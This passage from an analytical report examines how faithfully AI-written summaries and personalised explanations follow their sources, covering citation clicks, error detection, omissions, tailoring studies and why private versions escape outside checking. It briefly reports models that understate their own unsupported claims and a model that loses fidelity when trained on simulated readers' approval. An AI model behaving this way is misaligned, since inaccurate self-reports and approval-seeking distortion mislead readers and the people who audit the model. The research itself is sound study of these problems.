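The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean checks, the hospital can put the error rate below about 10%, and after 100, below about 3%. To get below 1%, it needs 299 clean checks in a row. It also needs to draw them from many different versions, because errors cluster and it would learn much less from 299 claims in a few summaries of the same paper.

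The same bound applies to omissions if the hospital samples important points from the sources instead of claims from the versions. A reader with a single private version can't make close to 299 checks of either kind. At most, she can check that one version thoroughly.

### Whether readers look at the source

Google shows "AI Overviews", short AI-written summaries with links to sources, above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 US adults who let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

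The 1% is approximate because the researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and counted clicks on only the first three cited links. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

Searches that produce summaries also tend to be longer than other searches and are more often questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the gap in clicks on search results remained after they allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits. They do not claim that the summaries caused the gap, because nobody had assigned people to see the summaries.

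In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 US participants install a browser extension in January and February 2026. The extension hid AI Overviews for one randomly chosen group and left them in place for another. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who couldn't. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without. These counts include clicks from anywhere on the page, so the Overview's own links didn't make up for the loss. The draft is preliminary, but a later abstract from Agarwal (2026) reports a similar drop of 39.8%.

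Readers who don't open a cited page may have little reason to verify the answer, as with a shop's opening hours, or may check it by running another search. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. Their most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. An extra search can expose a factual mistake, but it can't show whether a summary matches its source.

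"Some of the time" could also mean very rarely. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded what people did instead of asking them. They had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine assistants and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every assistant, and most often with ChatGPT (about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were poor. The sample was very small, and some students may already have known the answers (one question was why leaves change colour). Still, they had been asked to judge accuracy, and they mostly did so without checking the references.

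### How citations affect trust

A link can raise readers' trust even if they never open it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people felt more confident in their answers when the AI's response came with sources. Those who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, although some still relied on it too much. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", but had also come across links to websites that didn't exist.

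Warren and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with source icons, a confidence rating, source icons plus a sentence about how far sources agreed, or nothing extra. These additions slightly affected how people rated the answer and the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever came with them.

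The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether source icons make people more likely to check. It does suggest that the icons alone won't mislead readers very much. The more worrying possibility is that readers take a citation as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer. Another interviewee assumed this about a high confidence rating, and concluded that the answer didn't need to be verified.

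### Whether people who check find the errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 members of the US public a table of details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles, such as where a study took place, what threatened the animal and what the researchers had found. The experimenters had replaced about 30% of the details with plausible wrong ones. Participants marked each detail correct or incorrect with one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, or a language model's explanation of why the detail was right or wrong.

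| Aid | Seconds per judgment | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people find errors. The three groups were similarly accurate, and the differences could be due to chance. But the people with explanations accepted nearly every answer, which makes most judgments right when 70% of the answers are correct but lets many errors through. They missed more than half of the wrong answers and were just as confident in their judgments as the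 other groups.

Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer, so their study was close to a worst case for explanations. When an answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why, but evidently it defended the answer persuasively often enough. The researchers suggest that a model might do less harm if it set out the case for and against a claim.

The detection rates for the other two groups are probably higher than an ordinary reader would achieve. The researchers excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material. The participants also knew that their job was to find mistakes, and one in every three or four answers contained one. Someone who has just seen fifty correct claims in a row may well pay less attention to the next. On the other hand, the participants had no personal stake in the answers, unlike a patient deciding about a drug.

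Given these figures, the earlier sampling calculations look optimistic, because they assumed that a checker recognises every error she meets. If she recognises only 74% of them, her chance of missing both errors when she traces five claims out of 20 rises from 55% to about 66%. For the hospital, if such checkers found no errors in 299 checks, that would put the error rate below about 1.4% rather than 1%. If they relied on a model's explanations, the limit would be about 2.5%.

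At 46 seconds each, checking five claims takes just under four minutes, and checking 20 takes about a quarter of an hour. The 299 checks would take nearly four hours. These times are for short articles written for the public, and checking claims against a trial paper would take longer.

### Excerpts, quotations and highlighting

Showing matching paragraphs cut the time per judgment by more than a quarter without noticeably reducing the number of errors caught. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts and quotations to bare links, and wanted to see which part of the source supported which claim. Readers can also search the source for an exact quotation in seconds.

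An excerpt can help a reader check what an answer says, but not what it leaves out. Irons and colleagues found their paragraphs by searching each article for the words of the answer. If an answer mentions relapses, this search brings up paragraphs about relapses, but probably not one about side effects. They mention an earlier study in which people working from retrieved passages were faster than people searching the full text, but missed more key information.

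Even for tracing claims, excerpts may work less well when the evidence is spread out. For simple facts such as a location, the type of aid made little difference. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate. They were clearly ahead of the group with explanations, but their lead over the group with paragraphs could have been chance. People with paragraphs were also more likely to reject a correct answer, perhaps because they couldn't find all of it in the three passages.

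Highlighting parts of an answer involves a similar trade-off. In one study cited by Warren and colleagues, people found answers easier to validate when the text was coloured by how factual it was. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. It is harder to say whether showing the source beside the version helps. All the participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment opened their material in a panel next to the answers, so the results can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the material.

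People should judge one claim at a time, however the source appears. Zhang and colleagues found that people may call a whole summary faithful despite an unfaithful sentence, and they saw the same pattern within sentences. When they split sentences into smaller claims, some sentences that people had labelled faithful contained a claim that the source didn't support. For example, a reader checking "In adults followed for a year, the drug cut relapses by a third" may find the adults, the year and the fall in relapses in the source, but miss that the trial found a reduction of a fifth.

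### Experts who know the source

To check a summary for omissions, someone has to know which points in the source are important. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 clinical notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note. They looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, then checked every sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant information that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

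| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (note against transcript) | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions (transcript against note) | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations in the notes, although, as they stress, a single hallucination was much more likely to be major than a single omission. Doctors who had only traced the notes back to the transcripts would have found 84 of the 370 major errors, or 23%. The real imbalance may be smaller, because one missing point can span several sentences of a conversation and be counted more than once, but it would have to be far smaller before checking for omissions stopped being worthwhile.

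Other people have repeated this result without the omission rate. Williams, for example, quotes only the 1.47% and the 44% when introducing the study of trial summaries described earlier. Both figures are correct, so a reader who checked only the claims in that sentence would find no error.

A small sample would usually have missed the hallucinations too. Someone who checked 20 random sentences from these notes would find no hallucinations about 74% of the time. She would need to check more than 460 sentences, or about 16 whole notes, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one major hallucination.

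Error rates also varied widely between the setups behind these averages. Asgari and colleagues generated 25 notes with each of 18 setups, changing the instructions or the steps but not the model. When the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. With the best instructions for structured notes, there were two major hallucinations and no major omissions. A hospital that checks one setup therefore learns little about another, even if both use the same model. This is a problem for personalised versions, where the instructions differ from reader to reader.

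GPT-4 is now an old model, and most of the researchers worked at Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucination rates in published work, and theirs is the lowest. Different tasks and ways of counting must account for some of that variation, but with rates this far apart, 1.47% is a poor guess for any untested product.

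These doctors' results aren't directly comparable with those of the members of the public in Irons and colleagues' experiment, who had easier texts and many more errors to find. But doctors are better placed to judge which omissions matter. A patient with the transcript could see that a sentence is missing from the note, but she may not know that it would change her treatment. Journalists have the same advantage as the doctors when they rate AI answers based on their own reporting. The patient does know some things that an outside expert doesn't. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. If a note wrongly states that she has no allergies, she can spot the error at once, whereas a doctor who wasn't there would need the transcript.

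Expert checking on this scale takes a lot of work. Each consultation had, on average, about 110 transcript sentences and 29 note sentences, and two doctors read them all. Asgari and colleagues call this approach expensive and unsustainable for large amounts of data, and suggest that model judges could do the first screening while clinicians inspect a sample of the results. Given what Irons and colleagues found, the clinicians should record their own verdicts before they see the judge's reasons, and their sample should include notes that the judge passed.

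## Experiments with texts tailored to different readers

A model's error rate depends heavily on its instructions, so tailoring those instructions to each reader could make some summaries or explanations less faithful. To test this, researchers can give a model the same source each time and change only the reader it writes for. Ideally, they would also have it write a version for no particular reader, because a tailored version may contain errors that the model would have made anyway.

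Versions for different readers ought to differ, so not every difference between them is an error.

### Legitimate and distorting changes

The invented trial could interest a clinician, a patient and an insurer. Each might get a fair version or a distorted one.

| Reader | A fair version | A distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | "Relapse within a year: 24% on the drug, 30% on placebo (number needed to treat, 17). Serious side effects: 6% and 2% (number needed to harm, 25)." | "The drug prevents relapse in adults (number needed to treat, 17)." |
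| Patient | "Out of 100 people on the drug, about 24 relapsed within a year, compared with 30 on a dummy pill. Six had serious side effects, compared with two." | "The drug cut relapses by a fifth, and most people had no serious side effects." |
| Insurer | "For every 100 people treated, about six fewer relapsed within a year than on placebo, and four more had serious side effects. The trial did not test the drug against other treatments." | "The drug tripled serious side effects and lowered the relapse rate by only six percentage points." |

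The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a relapse, here 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17. The number needed to harm is the equivalent for side effects, here 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25. Most clinicians know these terms but most patients don't, so it makes sense to use them only in the version for clinicians. Changes to length and order are usually harmless too.

The distorted versions for the patient and the insurer contain only true statements. The patient's version is the familiar one, which plays up the benefit. The insurer's version plays up the harm by giving the harm as a proportional change and the benefit in percentage points. If the insurer refused to pay for the drug, the patient and the insurer could argue about the decision without realising that they had read about the same results.

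One way to test a set of versions is to ask readers of each how much the drug reduced relapses and how much harm it added. Readers of the fair versions would give compatible answers. With the distorted versions, the clinician couldn't answer the second question, and the insurer would know that serious side effects had tripled but not how common they were.

Deciding which points a version may leave out is harder. Williams compared summaries for three audiences and defined faithfulness differently for each. Summaries for healthcare providers had to cover doses and which patients the trial admitted, while summaries for payers (insurers and others who decide what to fund) had to cover statistical significance and comparisons with other treatments. The definitions for providers and patients included side effects but the one for payers did not, although the scoring scheme covered them for every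 audience. A safer rule would be to include in every version any point that could reverse a reader's decision, and to let only the rest vary.

Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a similar rule for explanations of fact-checks in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*. A rewrite may change the organisation, emphasis, level of detail and wording, but it must keep the verdict, factual claims, attributions and necessary qualifications. The rule works well except that it allows changes in emphasis, which can do a lot of damage by themselves, as the insurer's distorted version shows.

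### One trial record, three audiences

Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 trials for three audiences, which produced 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. No audience consistently got more faithful summaries than the others. The patients' summaries did slightly worse on unsupported claims, which Williams had expected because plain language requires more paraphrasing and inference.

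This is weak evidence that the audience makes little difference. If the annotator divided the 51 scored outputs evenly, each audience had 17, and each combination of model and audience had five or six. With so few outputs, a real difference could easily go unnoticed, and the slightly worse result for patients could be chance. Every prompt also named an audience, so there is no untailored version for comparison.

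A small entailment model scored all 1,800 summaries, but its scores can't make up for the missing annotations. They had a correlation of only 0.30 with the annotator's overall scores, and virtually no correlation (−0.06) with the scores for unsupported claims, which were the most common failure.

Williams also tried adding abstracts of related papers to the prompts. This raised the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of sentences that passed the cut-off by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a gain this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but few readers would notice it. The scorer can't detect unsupported claims, so we can't tell from this gain whether the abstracts reduced them.

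### Meeting summaries with and without a reader

Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* because they ran the same system with and without personalisation. Their system, FRAME, uses GPT-4o to extract facts from a meeting transcript, rate their relevance, arrange them in an outline and write a summary from it. They personalised the summaries either by having the model role-play the reader or by using their own method, SCOPE, in which the model first answered nine questions about the reader's background, goals and needs, then used its answers to choose facts.

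A model judge rated the summaries for general faults on a five-point scale, where lower scores are better. The medians below come from 50 recorded and 50 simulated meetings.

| Fault | Meetings | No reader specified | Role-play | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Recorded | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Omission | Recorded | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucination | Simulated | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Omission | Simulated | 1 | 2 | 1 |

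Kirstein and colleagues conclude that SCOPE personalises summaries without a loss of general quality. The results on the simulated meetings fit this conclusion, but on the recorded ones even SCOPE was a point worse for both omissions and hallucinations. The omission scores may be unfair to tailored summaries, which should leave out what their reader doesn't need. This concern doesn't apply to hallucinations, but those scores varied widely between meetings. A median on a five-point scale also usually moves in whole steps, so a one-point difference may exaggerate a small change.

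Role-play did worse than no tailoring in all four comparisons. A likely reason is that a model playing a project manager has to imagine her thoughts about the meeting, and can then report them as if somebody had expressed them. Five human raters also compared the methods on 20 meetings. For factual errors, where lower is again better, they gave SCOPE a median score of 2 and role-play 3.5. The raters were judging on behalf of readers described to them, but they could check a summary's facts without being its intended readers.

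### Fact-checks rewritten for simulated readers

Wen and colleagues took existing explanations of why a claim was true or false and had a language model rewrite each one in four styles: direct, evidence-led, reasoning-led and plain language. A second model checked whether each rewrite kept the verdict, made only claims that the evidence supported, and avoided overstating that evidence. Rewrites that failed went through up to two rounds of revision.

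A third model then simulated the readers. It received a profile with details such as a reader's age, education, news habits and preference for careful or intuitive thinking, and chose the rewrite that this person would like best. Wen and colleagues used these choices to train a small model with 4 billion parameters to write personalised explanations. They tested it on 271 new claims, each with ten invented readers, and three language models voted on whether each rewrite passed the fidelity check.

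The small model passed 74.0% of the time before training and 95.8% afterwards. Among larger models with no special training for the task, GPT-6 Astra passed 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 83.2%. Tailoring therefore need not introduce many unsupported claims, although the result depends heavily on the model. Wen and colleagues did not test untailored rewrites, so some failures may come from rewriting in general.

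The simulated readers were poor judges of fidelity. They preferred Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites to the originals in 83% to 86% of comparisons, even though about one rewrite in six failed the check. Developers of an assistant might therefore see high satisfaction while its explanations become less faithful to the evidence.

The small model became somewhat less faithful in the second stage of training. After the first stage, its rewrites passed the fidelity check 95.4% of the time and beat the original in 82.7% of comparisons. In the second stage, it wrote new explanations and learned from the ones that simulated readers preferred. Its rewrites then won 89.8% of comparisons but passed only 93.3% of the time. A variant that learned from only the top-ranked explanation in each group won 91.4% and passed 88.3%. Fidelity fell even though every explanation used as a good example had passed the check.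 These figures come from one grader instead of three, and the drop in the final version is small, but personalised systems that learn from approval could have the same problem.

The check also misses omissions. One of the claims was that the Earth has more than enough plant life to deal with carbon dioxide. Two readers described as careful thinkers got several paragraphs, with the caveat that the evidence didn't quantify how much carbon dioxide plants and oceans can absorb. A third, described as intuitive, got the verdict and a single sentence of explanation. (He was also the one with a postgraduate education, while one of the careful readers had secondary education or less.)

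Losing that caveat does little harm because the claim is false either way. But if a system treated the invented trial the same way, the intuitive reader might get the relapse figures and nothing about side effects, and that version would pass all three parts of the check.

### The same news with a different slant

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) studied real readers in *News Customization with AI*. They built a news app called TailorMadeTimes, whose sliders let people make articles more positive, more negative, more entertaining or less complex. Some could also choose a liberal or conservative perspective, while others had a "Facts Only" option instead. The sliders changed how the app presented the news but not which stories it covered.

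To keep the facts the same across versions, the app first used a language model to shorten each Associated Press article to a "Regular" version of about 300 words, then based all the other versions on it. The app instructed the model not to omit or invent anything and blocked unsuitable combinations, such as an entertaining version of a story about a death.

Chopra and colleagues checked 59,092 versions. Software extracted the factual claims from each and separated the core facts (who did what, and why it matters) from supporting detail. It then looked for the Regular version's core facts in the rewrite to detect omissions, and for the rewrite's core facts in the Regular version to detect additions. Matching by similarity of meaning found about 82% of the facts in each direction. A language model re-examined the rest, which raised the share found to about 96%.

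The 96% figure may be too high. The language model checked only facts that had failed to match, so it could correct facts wrongly marked as unmatched but not those wrongly marked as matched. The comparison was also with the Regular version, so it can't show what the app lost when it shortened the original article, though research assistants separately checked the rewrites against the Associated Press articles. The tailored articles that Yu and colleagues studied kept only about 75% of the essential points. The two figures measure different things, but at least some of the gap probably comes from the teams' different baseline texts.

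Changing the mood had the largest effect on the core facts. More Positive versions left out 8.7% of the Regular version's core facts, and 8.2% of the core facts in More Negative versions were not in the Regular version. Changing the politics had little effect, as the liberal and conservative versions kept 98.0% and 96.8% of the core facts.

Readers could still tell the political versions from the Regular one. In a separate test, 1,169 people were asked which of two versions had a liberal or conservative slant, and about 70% correctly picked the political rewrite over the Regular version. Guessing would have given 50%. A version can therefore pass a fact-by-fact comparison and still give people a noticeably different impression.

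One article was about Republican lawmakers "voicing concerns" over the Trump administration's plans to cut government spending and jobs. The conservative version called these "thoughtful concerns" about "ambitious" reforms, which adds praise but leaves the event recognisable. The More Positive version had the lawmakers "engaging in constructive discussions", which describes a different event. The liberal headline spoke of "bipartisan criticism", which is true only if Democrats had also criticised the plans.

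Removing opinion from a text can also remove content. In one of the paper's illustrations, the original sentence is a claim that reckless spending has raised the national debt unsustainably and put the economy at risk. The Facts Only rewrite keeps only the claim that spending has increased the debt. It drops the word "reckless", as intended, but also the warning about the economy, which might be an economist's considered forecast.

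People offered the political options spent 37% of their time in the Regular version. Democrats spent 24% in the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% in the conservative one. People offered the Facts Only option spent 46% of their time there and only 18% in Regular, even though Regular was the default. Almost nobody wanted more negative news. The researchers paid people to use the app for the first ten days, but the pattern was similar after the payments stopped.

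Most of these readers didn't use personalisation to get news that flattered their politics, though partisans spent about a quarter of their time doing so. But the readers chose from labelled options and could move a slider back to see what had changed. An assistant that guesses a reader's politics from past chats may give her a slanted version without labelling it or letting her choose.

### Versions for a reader who does not exist

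An assistant can also guess wrong about the reader. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) examines how often models invent traits for their users. Its test, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about a fictional person, such as a job and a hobby, and sets it six tasks, ranging from choosing a $100 birthday present to describing the person's apartment.

Another language model sorted every claim about the person into four groups: claims that repeated the facts, claims one common-sense step from the facts, stereotypes, and claims with no basis. A human who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model in 95% of cases on whether a claim was acceptable (in the first two groups). Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or had no basis.

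These rates don't apply to summaries. The highest rate, 59%, was for describing a stranger's apartment from three facts, which nobody can do without making things up. The rate for presents was 27%. MirageBench also gives the models no source text, so it measures only faithfulness to the user's own statements.

But an invented trait can determine which version a reader gets. Suppose a patient asks an assistant several precise questions about doses, and the assistant wrongly infers that she is a nurse. She might get the summary of the trial written for clinicians, which gives the number needed to treat. Every claim in it would match the paper, but she might not understand any of it. Someone checking the summary against the paper would find nothing wrong unless they also knew who had asked for it.

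Such mistakes may persist. In a follow-up with only two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Most models kept adding inferred traits, and the ones that added them fastest rarely removed any. But the instructions were to preserve earlier entries, which would encourage this buildup.

Asking the model to check its own claims helps only partly. The models were moderately good at picking out their weaker claims, but those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to have the most, according to the outside judge. With only 12 models, the second pattern could be due to chance.

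### What simulated readers can show

Only TailorMadeTimes had people reading for themselves. Williams specified audiences through instructions in a prompt, Kirstein and colleagues used descriptions of readers, and the other two studies used lists of traits. The lack of real readers matters less for faithfulness than for other outcomes, because a version can be checked against its source without them. Wen and colleagues' fidelity results could be sound even if no one resembles their profiles. But real profiles may be harder to handle, since they can include years of conversations with contradictions and irrelevant details.

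A tailored version may still not suit its reader. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports tailored to the papers a scientist chooses. It did well in tests with simulated users and model judges. The team then watched 21 researchers use it in 90-minute interviews. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. For example, some profiles made sweeping claims from a few papers, and some proposed adjustments would have narrowed the report too much.

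The team then gave four language models the same information as the users and asked them to predict what each user had liked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. The test covered one tool for one profession, but the result is a good reason to doubt that Wen and colleagues' simulated readers chose what real readers would have chosen.

Model judges can also miss obvious faults. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) added up to five irrelevant sentences to summaries of scientific papers. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, only two of its many ratings fell reliably. Wen and colleagues used newer models, which may well detect more, but they too relied on models for every judgment.

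### Faithfulness and understanding

These experiments suggest that a capable system can tailor a text without adding many false claims. The systems that did best worked from content that had already been written or extracted. TailorMadeTimes reworded one short summary, Wen and colleagues' models reworded an existing explanation, and FRAME extracted its facts before choosing among them. When Kirstein and colleagues merged some of FRAME's stages in a test on untailored summaries, the omission score rose from 1 to 4. An assistant that reads a paper and explains it to a particular person in one step may therefore do worse than these systems.

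The evidence on omissions and emphasis is less reassuring. Wen and colleagues didn't test for omissions, but other researchers did and found that tailored versions often left information out. The political rewrites show that emphasis can change even when nearly every core fact is kept. A provider could therefore truthfully report that 99% of its personalised explanations passed a fidelity check, while some readers might still misunderstand the source.

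People accept these risks because they hope to understand more, but none of these studies tested whether readers of a tailored version understood its source better. In Kirstein and colleagues' study, human raters thought that SCOPE's summaries suited the described readers' level of knowledge, but a summary can do that without helping readers learn more. Chopra and colleagues did test their readers' knowledge of the news and found that customisation made no difference to it, although people were more satisfied. Their app gave everyone the same stories, whether or not they could customise them, so a large gain was unlikely.

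A tailored version can leave out some of a paper's points and still leave its reader better informed. Suppose the trial paper makes ten important points and a patient takes in four of them when she reads it, but takes in seven of the eight points in a plain version. To measure this gain, researchers would have to test readers on all ten points, including the two that the plain version dropped. If one of those was the rise in serious side effects, the patient would know more about the trial but might still make the wrong decision about the drug.

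## The theory of why private versions escape outside checking

If a hospital leaflet about the invented trial leaves out the rise in serious side effects, the hospital can learn of the omission as long as one of the leaflet's thousands of readers notices and writes in. A private version with the same omission has only one reader. A short calculation shows how much protection the other readers provide.

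### The chance that anybody reports an error

Let q be the chance that one reader notices an error and reports it, and n the number of readers who see it. Each reader fails to report the error with probability 1 − q. If readers act independently, they all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.001, so one reader in a thousand would report the missing risk. The true value will depend on the error and the readers. If 10,000 people read the leaflet, the chance that nobody reports the error is about 1 in 22,000, so the hospital will almost surely hear about it.

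Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 private versions instead, and the same error appears in 100 of them. The chance that anyone reports it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A report also achieves less, because it corrects only one copy unless the provider acts on it. For a 95% chance of a report, about 3,000 people would have to see the error.

The comparison slightly favours the leaflet because its error reaches 10,000 people, while the error in the private versions reaches only 100. To even this out, suppose that every private version contains an error, with 100 different errors each appearing in 100 versions. Readers would then send about ten reports in either case. With the leaflet, all ten would be about the same error. On average, the first would come from about the thousandth reader, and the hospital could then correct the text for later readers. With the private versions, most of the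 ten reports would be about different errors, and if each report corrected only one version, 9,990 would still be wrong.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that one reader missing an error is no evidence that the next reader will miss it too. This is often false, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that readers can't notice half of all errors, and that each reader has a 0.002 chance of noticing and reporting any of the others. The average chance is still 0.001, but the probability that someone reports an error in the leaflet falls from nearly 100% to 50%. For the private versions, it falls only from 9.5% to 9.1%. Shared blind spots therefore remove much of the leaflet's advantage, though its errors are still far more likely to be reported.

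### Who sees the text

Tailoring can also lower q, because the people most likely to report an error may never see it. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues made this argument about online adverts in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021). Readers of a printed newspaper know that its other readers see the same adverts, but readers of its website can't assume this, because advertisers choose adverts for each visitor. Milano and colleagues call this lack of shared context "epistemic fragmentation".

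Advertising regulators have traditionally relied on complaints, and Milano and colleagues report that these come mostly from concerned third parties and rarely from the people an advert harms. A financial adviser might report an advert for a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report one that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Both know enough to recognise the problem and are unlikely to fall for the advert themselves. If the advertiser shows these adverts only to people in debt or to teenagers, the adviser and the teacher never see them. The people who see them are also less likely to complain. Milano and colleagues give the example of a sexist car advert that reaches only people who agree with the stereotype.

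The same could happen with the trial. Suppose 18 of the leaflet's 10,000 readers are pharmacists, each with a 50% chance of reporting the missing risk, and every other reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average chance is still about 0.001, but pharmacists would make about 90% of the expected reports. An assistant would probably give pharmacists a version with full figures and keep the softer wording for patients. If the error appears only in 100 patients' versions, the chance that anyone reports it is about 1%, compared with 9.5% when q was 0.001 for everyone.

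Adverts are easier to check than AI explanations in some ways and harder in others. An advertiser usually shows many people the same advert, and the big platforms keep public collections of adverts, whereas an assistant may never write the same explanation twice. But a patient who asks about a trial paper has a source to check, and someone looking at an advert usually doesn't. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the idea of epistemic fragmentation to individual predictions in healthcare and insurance, which are closer to the patient's case than adverts are.

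Epistemic fragmentation is also different from a "filter bubble", in which a person sees only views like her own. Milano and colleagues point out that someone can see a wide range of adverts and still not know what other people see. Similarly, an assistant could give every patient a balanced explanation, which would make errors less likely, but a pharmacist still couldn't check those explanations for the remaining errors on the patients' behalf.

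### Errors concentrated in a few readers

An auditor who can obtain a sample of private versions doesn't have to wait for complaints. But a sample mainly shows what the average reader gets, so she may miss errors that personalisation has concentrated in a small group.

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users get a serious error in 20% of their versions, perhaps because the assistant misjudges how much they already know, and everyone else gets none. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%. An auditor draws 299 versions at random, enough that finding no serious errors would put the error rate below 1% by the 3/n rule. She has a 0.996²⁹⁹, or about 30%, chance of finding none. She could then correctly report that fewer than 1% of versions contain a serious error, even though 2% of users get one in a fifth of their versions.

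Finding an error might not help her much. She has a 36% chance of finding exactly one, which would look like an isolated mistake. Only about six of her 299 versions would come from the affected group, too few for her to notice a pattern unless she already suspected one.

If she knew which group to examine, checking 14 versions from it would give her a better than 95% chance of finding an error. If she sampled from all users, she would need 748. Milano and colleagues see this as a difficulty for regulators, who have to know which audiences to monitor. They mention that the UK's Advertising Standards Authority used simulated children to see what adverts a child would get online. That works because regulators can easily guess that children need protection, but they would find it much harder to guess, for example, that an assistant fails patients who ask very precise questions.

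An auditor who can't guess which groups are bad could test every group separately. To show that the error rate is below 1% in each of 50 groups, she needs 50 × 299 = 14,950 clean checks. At the 46 seconds per judgment that Irons and colleagues measured for people with the full article, this would take about 190 hours. Each of those judgments covered one detail, so checking whole versions would take longer. Some bad groups would also pass by luck, since a group with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 299 clean results.

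Fifty groups is also a modest number, since five age bands, five levels of education and two sexes are enough to produce it. Adding three levels of medical knowledge makes 150 groups and 44,850 checks. Real reader profiles are more detailed, and a profile built from years of conversations may fit only one person. The auditor's findings may also go out of date when the provider changes the model or its instructions.

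### Two copies that ought to match

Two patients with copies of the same leaflet can compare them, and the words should be identical. If they aren't, one copy may be an old edition or a misprint, or somebody may have altered it. The patients can spot the difference without seeing the trial paper or even understanding the leaflet. A computer can do the same by comparing checksums.

Private versions ought to differ, so a difference between two of them doesn't show that either is unfaithful to its source. If one patient's explanation gives the rates of serious side effects and her neighbour's doesn't, the assistant may have left out something important, or the neighbour may have asked only about relapses. A match is also weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because both could omit the same risk. The two patients could compare the information about the drug's benefits and harms rather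 than the wording, but they would have to know which questions to ask and show each other explanations that might reveal their medical histories.

Millard (2025), in *The Shadow of the Machine*, traces the idea of a "definitive edition" to the printing press and notes that scholarly citation depends on it. He expects AI agents to remix the same text differently for each reader, and asks whether there would still be one text. There would be in the trial's case, because the paper stays fixed and anyone can cite it. But if a patient cites only the paper, other people can't tell from the citation how her assistant explained it to her.

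A reader could ask the assistant whether it left anything out. However, *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that, for automated decisions, a user cannot verify that a remote system's explanation is truthful from that explanation alone, although comparing many explanations can expose contradictions.

### How public logs use the comparison

Web security similarly depends on comparing copies. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's site to an impostor, the impostor could show it to a few victims. Everyone else, including the bank, would see the real certificate and have no reason to object.

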